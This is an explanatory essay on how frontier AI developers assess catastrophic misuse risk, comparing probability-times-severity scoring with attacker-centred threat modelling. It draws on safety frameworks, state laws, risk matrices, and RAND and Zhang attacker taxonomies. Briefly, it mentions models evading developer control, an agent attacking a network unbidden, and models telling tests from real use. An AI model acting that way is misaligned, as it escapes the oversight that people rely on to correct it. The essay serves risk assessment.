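# Likelihood and Impact or Threat Actors: How AI Developers Should Assess Catastrophic Misuse Risk

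## What is being compared, and why it matters for AI developers

Catastrophic misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an artificial intelligence model to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Companies that build the most capable models try to judge this risk before they release one, and they draw on two older traditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk in safety engineering as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is the likelihood-and-impact framing. Security analysts more often begin with the attacker, asking who might attack, what those people want, what they can do and by which route. This is the threat-actor-centred framing. A threat actor is any person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm, described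 by skill, resources, time and aim.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The developers released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. A company in that position might have a finished model, ambiguous test results and a release date.

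An assessor who uses likelihood and impact estimates how likely it is that someone will use an AI model to make and release a weapon in a given year, and how many people would die. The assessor then multiplies the two estimates or places them on a grid of ratings, and compares the result with the level of risk the company has decided it can accept.

An assessor who starts from threat actors lists possible attackers, such as a biology graduate working alone, a funded group with two trained microbiologists, and a state weapons programme. For each attacker, the assessor traces the work from obtaining a pathogen to releasing it, identifies the step where that attacker would get stuck, and checks whether the model would get them past it. The assessor may never consider how often such attackers appear.

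The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same model. In an invented example, twenty groups in the world have both the training and the wish to kill at random, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year, and the model raises their chance of success from almost nothing to 10%. The expected rate is then one successful attack in 5,000 years. If an attack would kill a thousand people, the average is one death every five years, and an assessor using likelihood and impact could reasonably approve the release. An assessor who starts from threat actors would see that groups that previously could not finish a weapon now sometimes can, and would hold the model back until safeguards were ready.

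The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose every attacker on the list still fails at the same laboratory step. The actor-centred assessor finds no route to harm. The likelihood-and-impact assessor, unwilling to put the risk at zero, assigns each of 100 million users a 1 in 100 billion chance per year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, which gives an average of 10,000 deaths a year. Nearly all of that figure comes from multiplying the assessor's remaining doubt by a very large harm, and no test could confirm it.

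### Frameworks, thresholds and the vocabulary of risk

A developer usually makes this decision under a frontier safety framework, its published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a framework by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

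Nine of the twelve companies use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. The company starts with a threat model, a structured account of who could deliberately cause harm, how, and to what targets. It divides this into threat scenarios, each setting out the steps by which a particular actor could cause a particular harm. It then works out which abilities would let a model make a scenario much easier to carry out, and tests for them during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must tighten security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run, and protect the deployed product with measures such as filters that block dangerous requests. Nine companies also set conditions under which they would stop a deployment because protections were inadequate, and eight set conditions for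 halting development.

The term "threat model" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In cybersecurity, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it normally refers to threats against a system, such as the ways a thief could break into a bank's network. In AI safety, it often refers to threats the system poses to others.

A capability threshold is a proxy for risk. It is a practical one because a company can test what its model does but has no comparable way to test how many people want to commit mass murder. Ziosi and colleagues object that the proxy captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out the model's surroundings, including actual attackers. A model may cross a threshold when nobody is trying to exploit it, or fall just below one when several groups are. Some developers now supplement the proxy. The version history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026)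 records both a commitment to reports that quantify risk across all deployed models and a later revision of one weapons threshold to better fit its threat model, so a single company can use both framings within a few months.

Three more terms recur in these policies, and people sometimes use them interchangeably. Uplift is how much better an actor does with the model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists without it. Residual risk is the risk left after accounting for safeguards. The table shows how they differ, using invented numbers for one kind of attack of fixed severity.

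| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.05 | 2% | 0.0010 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.05 | 6% | 0.0030 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.05 | 3% | 0.0015 |

The third column shows that the model's uplift to the attacker's chance of success is four percentage points without safeguards and one with them. The residual risk is 0.0015 attacks a year. The marginal risk, which is the difference from the top row, is 0.0020 before safeguards and 0.0005 after. If attempts were ten times rarer, the uplift would be the same but every figure in the last column would fall by a factor of ten, so a trial that measures uplift cannot determine the risk without some estimate of how often people try. The table also assumes that the model does not change the number of attempts, but a model that made an attack look easy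 might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline used. Ziosi and colleagues found developers measuring it against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves can hide a steady increase in risk. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level.

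### What the law counts as catastrophic

In the United States "catastrophic risk" now has a statutory meaning. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the list of bills kept by the state's emergency services office, Cal OES (2025). Its text, in the copy held by the document archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

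- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced an earlier term with "catastrophic risk," as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's and take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has adopted a nearly identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's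 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and independent audits begin a year later.

The definition sets exact thresholds for severity, at fifty people and a billion dollars, but its standard for probability, "foreseeable and material," is vague. It also doesn't specify who the attacker is. "Expert-level" describes the model's assistance, which could go to a teenager or a government laboratory. Developers therefore can't derive either framing from the statute.

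One exclusion resembles a marginal-risk test. A risk does not count if it comes from a model giving out information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without using any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model of the kind these laws regulate). The baseline is what people could find through sources such as libraries and search results, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same answer. However, the exclusion refers only to information, and it is much less clear whether it would cover a model that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed, using facts that are all in textbooks.

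Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, and reviews both before deployment. The company chooses the method. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains this design as a bargain in which companies devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. Whether a company assesses risk by likelihood and impact or by threat actor therefore affects what evidence those bodies can check. Officials can test little about a probability published without its assumptions, and a detailed attacker profile may be too sensitive to publish.

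Developers' own definitions can differ from the statutory one. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Many companies also specify how skilled the person using the model would be, which the state laws do not. A risk that one company tracks closely may be missing from another's framework.

### Misuse, malfunction and accident

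The statutory definition covers two kinds of event. In its findings, California's legislature refers to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction and add a category of systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. Their malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability, as when someone relies on a model's false answer, and loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

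Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. Assistance with a weapon normally counts as misuse, and a model evading its developer's control does not. The clause on unsupervised cyberattacks covers both misuse, as when a criminal directs an AI agent to attack a hospital network and walks away, and malfunction, as when an agent with a harmless assignment breaks into the network on its own. Because the clause covers only unsupervised attacks, it also seems to miss a clear case of misuse, in which a skilled hacker directs the model at every step and does a billion dollars of damage.

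The comparison between the two framings concerns misuse. Past accidents are a fair guide to future ones, because a corroded valve fails at much the same rate whatever the engineers write in their safety plan. But someone planning an attack is an adaptive adversary, who can read the plan and change target or method in response to defences, so a probability estimated before the defences went up may no longer hold afterwards. Models that act against instructions are an intermediate case, because they too can respond to scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. In that case, though, the developer has to investigate the model's own behaviour, and a description of an outsider's skills, budget and motives would be of little help.

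### Four uses of a risk score

An assessment ends in a risk score, which may be a number, a band or a verbal rating. Developers use the score and the analysis behind it to find risks, design tests, compare risks and decide whether to release a model. A method that works well for one of these tasks can work poorly for another.

The worst mistake a company can make when looking for risks is to leave one out. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do, and are less systematic about the tools a model can access and the setting in which people use it. Records of past incidents only partly fill this gap. They omit attacks that nobody has tried yet, and because reporting is voluntary, they tend to cover incidents that have attracted attention.

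Test designers need enough detail to decide how much biology the imagined user knows, which step of the work to test, how many attempts to allow and what software the model may use. If they allow fewer attempts or weaker tools than a real attacker would have, the test will understate the danger. Even a well-founded estimate of one attack in 5,000 years does not provide that detail.

Developers need a common scale to compare risks. A company with one spare team of engineers may have to choose between improving its filters for biology and improving its monitoring for cyberattacks. It cannot tell from profiles of two attackers which matters more, but it might be able to tell from a numerical score. Ziosi and colleagues warn, though, that scores can leave out uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare unlike risks or allocate resources.

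Before a model is released, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The American aviation regulator says the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly set their own limits, in the form of capability thresholds. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin, to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out, and that company frameworks tend to judge each risk separately, with little or no account of how to add them up. A model could therefore pass on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks without anyone having decided whether the total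 risk was acceptable.

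## Risk as likelihood and impact

A company that wants to add up its risks must first define risk, and the standards it could use differ. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Ziosi and colleagues note that this includes opportunities as well as harms, so a product launch that might earn more than planned carries risk in this sense. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk as the probability of harm to people combined with its severity. Ziosi and colleagues prefer this definition for frontier AI, where protecting human life is the main objective. The choice affects which misuse harms a developer counts. If a stranger used a model to poison a reservoir and the developer lost nothing, an assessor following Guide 51 would count the harm, but one following ISO 31000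 would count it only if the developer had made public safety one of its objectives.

The commonest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, describes risk as an expected value, the probability of an undesired event times its consequences, in units such as euros per year. Adding up these products over every possible outcome gives the expected harm:

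expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here each p is the yearly probability of one outcome and each x is the damage it would do.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to this formula. They treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the whole set:

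R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" describes risk as "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence". It defines risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would cause. An analyst can calculate expected harm from this list but cannot recover the list from the expected harm. To summarize the list in a graph called a risk curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The curve shows the probability of at least ten deaths, at least a hundred, and so on.

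Critics of nuclear risk studies pointed out that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for all the scenarios the analysts had not thought of and giving it a probability too. They also argued that incompleteness cannot count against one option alone, because the analysis of every alternative is also incomplete. This second argument is weaker when one option is to wait a few months and the missing scenarios mostly concern what a new model can do.

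### Frequency and degree of belief

"Likelihood" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the number of times a year that a turbine shuts down unexpectedly. A degree of belief is a measure of what someone knows. Kaplan and Garrick use the word "probability" only for degrees of belief, and they use frequencies to calibrate the scale. For example, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will produce number 632 or lower. You can then apply the same scale to an event that will happen once or never.

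Nearly all estimates of catastrophic misuse are degrees of belief. "One successful attack in 5,000 years" looks like a frequency, but no one has 5,000 years of observations to base it on. Kaplan and Garrick think a lack of data is a reason to use probability, though some people conclude the opposite. They define statistics as the handling of data, and probability as the handling of a lack of data.

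They combine the two meanings by putting a probability on the frequency itself. Suppose one assessor is confident that a particular attack will succeed at a rate of once in 1,000 years. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that the attack is impossible and a 10% chance that it will succeed once in 100 years. Both estimates average once in 1,000 years, so an assessment that reports only the average would not distinguish them. But a laboratory trial proving the attack feasible would not change the first assessor's estimate and would multiply the second's by ten, so money for a trial is much better spent in the second case.

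Kaplan and Garrick also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same probabilities. This is nearly true for turbines, because the evidence soon outweighs whatever each engineer believed beforehand. But there is so little evidence about misuse that estimates depend mostly on starting beliefs, and two experts who have read the same reports can differ by a factor of a hundred without either making a mistake in reasoning.

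### What a single product hides

A 0.1 yearly chance of 100 deaths and a 0.00001 yearly chance of a million deaths both have an expected harm of 10 deaths a year. Over a decade, the smaller disaster has a 65% chance of happening at least once, and the larger one has a 0.01% chance. Hospitals can prepare for a hundred casualties, and authorities can learn from one such event. A million deaths would overwhelm any hospital system, and authorities would have no earlier case to learn from.

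The estimate for the smaller disaster is also easier to check. If the true chance were ten times lower than the assessor thought, a few decades without such a disaster would make that clear. But if the assessor had underestimated the chance of the larger disaster by a factor of ten, expected harm would be 100 deaths a year, and the error would probably go undetected for several lifetimes.

An assessor can give large disasters extra weight and still produce a single score. For example, raising the death toll to the power of 1.2 before multiplying it by the likelihood makes the million-death risk about six times as bad as the other. But nothing in the data supports 1.2 over 1.0 or 1.5, and a reader who sees only the final score will not know that someone chose the exponent. Kaplan and Garrick describe this kind of weighting and doubt that it is worth the information it discards. They would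 rather show decision-makers the two risk curves side by side and ask how much they would pay to have one instead of the other.

They similarly argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only in return for a benefit, and only if the same benefit is not available with less risk. By this reasoning, a developer whose model falls below a numerical risk limit should still add an inexpensive filter if it would halve the remaining risk.

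### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of impact along the other, and a rating in each cell. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a five-by-five example in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a manual for government computer systems that many companies also use. Managers like these grids because they are quick to read and require no statistics.

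Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. The categories are also no basis for dividing a budget between countermeasures. Because both axes depend on judgement, two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

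A small example shows how the ratings go wrong. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each scale is split at 0.5. An event is rated high if it falls in the upper half of both scales, medium if it falls in the upper half of only one, and low if it falls in the lower half of both.

| Event | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
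| B | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Medium |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Low |
| D | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Medium |

The matrix ranks event A above event B, although B's expected loss is nearly twice as large, and event D above event C, although C's is more than twice as large. If likelihood and severity added up to 0.8 for every risk on a company's list, as they do for C and D, every medium-rated risk would have a smaller expected loss than every low-rated one, and a manager would do better by choosing at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, where more severe events are rarer. Catastrophic misuse probably follows this pattern, since small frauds happen daily but no engineered pandemic has happened.

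Verbal labels can also mislead. In *Scales*, a set of lecture slides on security risk, Stølen (2021) asks over what interval something is "likely" on a scale running from "rare" to "guaranteed". An attack that is unlikely this month may be likely within ten years. NIST's scale for accidents puts everything rarer than once in ten years in its lowest likelihood band, so an event expected every 11 years and one expected every 5,000 years get the same label. NIST's grid rates very low likelihood combined with very high impact as "low" risk, and NIST describes a low-risk event as one expected to have "a limited adverse effect". A reader who saw only the final rating could mistake a possible catastrophe for a minor problem. However, NIST presents these scales as starting points for organisations to adapt.

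Some of these faults can be fixed. If each band covers values ten times larger than the band below, then moving up one band in severity and down one in likelihood leaves the expected harm about the same, and the designer can rate the cells to match. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to communicate risk, designed a grid on this principle, with larger cells for larger risks. Its paper *Which risk should I fix?* reports that the British government used the shape in its 2020 National Risk Register, but that people using the grid answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. An article in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who tested Cox's warning using the risk of infection from tainted blood, allow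 that a matrix can be useful for getting people to discuss which risks are high and which are low. That seems a fair use, as long as nobody approves a release based on the colour of a cell.

### Attackers inside the likelihood estimate

The two framings overlap in cybersecurity, where standard methods based on likelihood and impact already include a description of the attacker.

NIST tells assessors to rate each attacker on three scales. Capability covers expertise and resources. Intent runs from defacing a website to destroying an organisation's core business. Targeting covers how persistently the attacker goes after one victim. From these the assessor judges how likely the attacker is to begin an attack and how likely the attack is to do damage, then combines the two into an overall likelihood. NIST attaches yearly frequencies, such as 10 to 100 times a year, to its likelihood bands for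 accidents, but describes the bands for attackers only with phrases such as "highly likely". NIST explains in a footnote that the result is a score based on evidence, experience and judgement, not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

These scores can be too coarse to reflect what a model changes. Suppose an attacker is highly unlikely to try but would do very great harm if they succeeded, and a model raises their chance of success from "somewhat likely" to "almost certain". In NIST's tables, the overall likelihood stays low and the risk stays moderate, despite the large uplift.

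The software security foundation OWASP starts from the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact". To estimate likelihood, the assessor scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and averages them. Four describe the attackers (their skill, their motive, the opportunity they need and the size of the group), and four describe the weakness they would exploit. If several groups could attack, OWASP advises using the worst case, which is how an actor-centred analyst would begin.

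A group that expects little or no reward scores 1 for motive, but if every other factor scores 9, the average is still 8, well within the "high" band. If the score were a true probability, having almost no motive would pull it towards zero.

OWASP's skill score gives expert attackers 9 and people with no technical skills 1. A contributor to OWASP's discussion page *Talk:How to value the real risk* objects that an attack a baby could carry out with one click should score highest, since experts could do it as well. OWASP's instructions now open with a notice that this weighting has been debated for years and that the foundation will not accept changes to it. The objection is especially relevant to AI, where the worry is that a model will let novices do what only experts could do before. Under OWASP's scoring, a small team of experts gets 9 for skill and perhaps 2 for group size, a total of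 11. Unskilled members of the public get 1 and 9, a total of 10. As the threat spread to millions of people, the scores for ease of discovery and exploitation would probably rise, but the part of the score that describes the attackers would fall slightly.

Other methods include the attacker in the definition of likelihood. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Risk scoring*, a guide for people who build AI agents, calls a threat "unlikely" if only a state or a highly skilled attacker with inside knowledge could carry it out. This definition suits an ordinary business application, but it would work poorly for a frontier developer's model weights, because a foreign intelligence service may want them more than anyone else does. By contrast, OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017), which explains a ranking of common weaknesses in web applications, says the ranking does not account for how likely it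 is that an attacker will appear.

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, uses the same factors but measures them in units. Jack Jones, a security manager, devised the method, and the standards body The Open Group publishes it. FAIR defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. To calculate frequency, the analyst estimates how often attackers will act against the target and what share of those attempts will cause a loss. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come into contact with the target and how likely they are to act when they do. The share that succeeds depends on how the attackers' capability compares with the strength of the defences. Magnitude consists of primary losses, such as repairs and lost working time, and secondary losses, such as fines and lawsuits.

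The invented case of the twenty groups fits this structure. Together the groups make 0.002 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed with the model's help, and each success kills a thousand people, so the expected harm is 0.2 deaths a year. The actor-centred assessor, who wanted to hold the model back, focused on the 10% success rate, while the assessor who approved the release focused on the expected harm, which is calculated partly from that rate.

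NIST reaches a similar conclusion from practice. An assessor can begin with the attackers, the harms to avoid or the weaknesses in a system, and NIST says all three approaches use the same risk factors in a different order. The order still matters because an assessor can miss risks that are hard to see from one starting point, so NIST recommends checking the results from another.

The two framings are largely compatible as definitions. A full account of the attackers supplies the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's list, along with the damage and the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it may leave out how often anyone tries. Kaplan and Garrick call a list of scenarios and damages without probabilities a "hazard". An actor-centred assessment that doesn't estimate the number of attempts is somewhere between a hazard and a risk, and so is a capability threshold. People disagree about whether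 a developer can estimate that number well enough to act on it or should decide without it. The same dispute surrounds the formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence, which counter-terrorism analysts have used.

### Bands of likelihood and severity for AI

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group, has made the fullest proposal for applying the likelihood-and-impact framing to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from probabilistic risk assessment, a method that became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and aviation. In a nuclear plant, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core, estimate the probability of each, and add safeguards where they would most reduce the total probability of damage.

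In the version for AI, an assessor works through a catalogue of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and asks what harm each could lead to. The assessor then traces the pathways between the system and each harm, working from both ends, and splits complicated scenarios into parts that are easier to judge. The estimates also draw on test results. For example, an assessor studying whether a system could access private data without permission can use theory to identify possible attacks and then test which of them work. The assessor gives each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, in steps such as factors of ten, and records the supporting evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for decision-makers.

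Wisakanto and colleagues argue for estimating absolute risk partly because they see flaws in the alternatives. Benchmarks, laboratory tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can only show the minimum a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out a dangerous skill that it has. The results also come in forms that cannot be compared, such as a percentage on one test and a list of successful tricks from another. Company frameworks, in their view, rely on coarse categories and lack numerical thresholds that would prevent loose interpretation. An estimate of absolute risk would put all the evidence on one scale, and outsiders would have something definite to dispute because its assumptions would be written down.

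The comparison with safety-critical industries is persuasive, because regulators also require reactor designers to estimate the odds of accidents that have hardly ever happened. A developer that releases a model has in effect judged the risk to be low enough, whether or not it has written down a figure.

Wisakanto and colleagues also describe several limits to the comparison. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network can't be divided into parts that way, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Misuse is also harder to estimate because there are few records. Kaplan and Garrick estimate how often a turbine will shut down by combining that plant's own history with the histories of similar plants. If a type of model has been in use for three years without a catastrophic attack, that record is evidence against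 a rate much above one attack a year, since even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of three years without one. But the record can barely distinguish a rate of one attack in ten years from one in ten thousand.

Wide bands are reasonable given this ignorance, but they limit how the score can be used. If an assessor puts an attack's likelihood between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, and its toll between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the expected harm is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 deaths a year. A company can use a range that wide to separate a grave risk from a trivial one, but not to tell whether a new model has increased the risk. A model that tripled the rate of an attack from 0.001 to 0.003 a year would leave it in the same tenfold band, from 0.001 to 0.01. To notice such a change, a developer has to look at the estimates behind the score, especially how much the model helps each kind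 of attacker.

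## Risk as what a particular attacker can do

An assessor has to describe an attacker before judging how much a model helps them. Security analysts commonly do this in terms of capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what the attacker has to work with, including skill, knowledge, people and money. Intent is the wish to cause the harm and the willingness to accept consequences such as a prison sentence. Opportunity is access to whatever the attack needs, such as a target, the right materials or a place to work unnoticed.

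An attack needs intent, capability and opportunity. A virologist who doesn't want to hurt anyone is not a threat actor, although she could still cause an accident. A man who fantasises about poisoning a city but can't follow a laboratory protocol has only intent. A trained and determined group that can't obtain a pathogen lacks opportunity.

Knowing which element is missing helps a developer see what its model might change. Models mostly add capability, for instance by explaining why an experiment failed. They can also add opportunity, by finding a badly protected server. They probably affect intent less, though people may take up an idea they had dismissed as impossible if a model makes it seem feasible. An attacker can also acquire the missing element without a model. The man can enrol on a course, and the group can recruit a laboratory worker.

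### Three activities called threat modelling

Many methods called "threat modelling" do not produce this kind of description. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations and found no consensus on what the term covers. It can refer to at least three activities: describing attackers, mapping the steps of an attack, and listing a system's weaknesses. A team protecting a model's weights from theft might do all three.

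The team could use STRIDE to list weaknesses. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The team draws a diagram of its servers, storage and data flows, then considers the six types of threat for each part. It might discover that a backup server accepts connections without checking who is connecting. The team can find weaknesses like this without naming anyone who would exploit them.

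Attack trees and the Cyber Kill Chain both map the steps of an attack. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, here a copy of the weights, and branches for the routes to it, such as breaking into a server or bribing an employee. Each branch divides into smaller steps. If analysts add the cost and skill each step requires, they can work out which routes a given attacker could manage. The Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance through delivery of the malicious software to the theft or damage itself, and blocking any one of them stops the attack.

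MITRE ATT&CK describes such steps in detail, cataloguing tactics and techniques that investigators have seen in real incidents. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

The Diamond Model comes closer to describing attackers. An investigator records four features of each intrusion: the adversary, their capability, the infrastructure they used and the victim. If two break-ins involved the same server, the same group may be behind both. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the model helps to organise an investigation and does not set out what kinds of adversary exist. STIX, a standard language for exchanging threat intelligence, does sort attackers into twelve types and seven levels of sophistication, but analysts use these categories mainly to label the reports they share.

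AI companies combine these methods. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, recommends writing scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the Kill Chain stage and the estimated damage. A company needs a fairly exact description of the attacker to find the step where they would get stuck, because a step that defeats a student may take a professional only an afternoon.

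### RAND's five tiers

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted the attackers who might try to steal model weights into five tiers of "operational capacity". The lowest tier covers amateurs, the second covers opportunistic professionals, and the third covers crime syndicates and malicious insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by institutions with leading cyber capabilities, and the fifth covers the top-priority operations of the very best of those institutions.

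The researchers consider an attacker's headcount, expertise, infrastructure, money and time. A typical second-tier attacker is one person, proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. A fifth-tier operation may have the equivalent of a thousand people with skills years ahead of anything public. It can work for years with a state's resources and a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget is 100,000 times larger, so a company that says only that its weights are "secure against hackers" gives little information unless it specifies which hackers.

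The tiers classify operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency could belong in the fourth tier when it tries to steal a company's weights as routine work, and in the fifth if its government makes the theft a top priority. The scheme otherwise takes almost no account of intent.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report co-written by the security firm's chief executive. It says the researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. They also defined five levels of security. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same tiers to research know-how, which a spy might pick up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND calls this later framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". A company chooses which tier of attacker to keep out and can then look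 up what it would probably need, without anyone having to estimate how likely such an attacker is to come.

Many possible attackers would not fit on a single ladder like this, where skill, money and time all rise together. An expert with a grudge might have years to spare but no money, and a rich group might know nothing about biology.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors, a master's project at Tsinghua University, deals with this by rating six attributes separately. The purpose is to make developers commit to their assumptions about the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang found that companies' published policies often leave those assumptions vague or unstated.

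Technical sophistication means skill with AI. People in the lowest tier type prompts into an existing chatbot. Those in higher tiers run a model on their own machines, build automated workflows around it, or alter its weights. Domain knowledge is the expertise in biology, hacking or another relevant field that the attacker has without the model's help, including practical skills that people can't learn by reading. The organisation scale runs from one to four people who do everything themselves to an institution of a hundred or more that keeps its knowledge when members leave.

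Infrastructure is what the attacker can already use. Attackers in the lowest tier have only what anyone can get, those in the next can also use restricted facilities that someone else controls, such as a university laboratory, and those in higher tiers own their facilities. Money is a separate attribute that covers what the attacker could still spend, from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The last attribute, time horizon, runs from less than a day to more than six months.

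Zhang based the money and time tiers on records of real attackers. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The time tiers draw on 272 American terrorism cases, in which planning took 20 days or less in about a quarter and more than 285 days in another quarter. For cyberattacks, Zhang used a security company's figures on how long intruders stay in a network undetected. Zhang acknowledges that these two sources cover different phases of an attack, so a bomber and a hacker in the same tier may have prepared for very different lengths of time.

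Zhang gives the example of a small cell of home-grown extremists, which a broad label would misdescribe because the cell might have little money or equipment but considerable knowledge and patience. The profile below expands on this example. The exact tiers, and the ratings for technical sophistication and organisation, are illustrative.

| Attribute | The cell's tier | What it fixes in a test |
|---|---|---|
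| Technical sophistication | Basic: uses existing chatbots | Testers may try to talk the model out of a refusal but may not retrain it |
| Domain knowledge | Skilled: works and solves problems independently | Participants have relevant training, or testers give the model the steps such people would already know |
| Organisation | Siloed: three people share all the work | A few participants work together without specialist roles |
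| Infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Participants have no restricted data, software or laboratory |
| Money | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Spending on the model and other services stays within this range |
| Time horizon | Enduring: more than six months | Participants get repeated sessions, time to learn the tools and many attempts |

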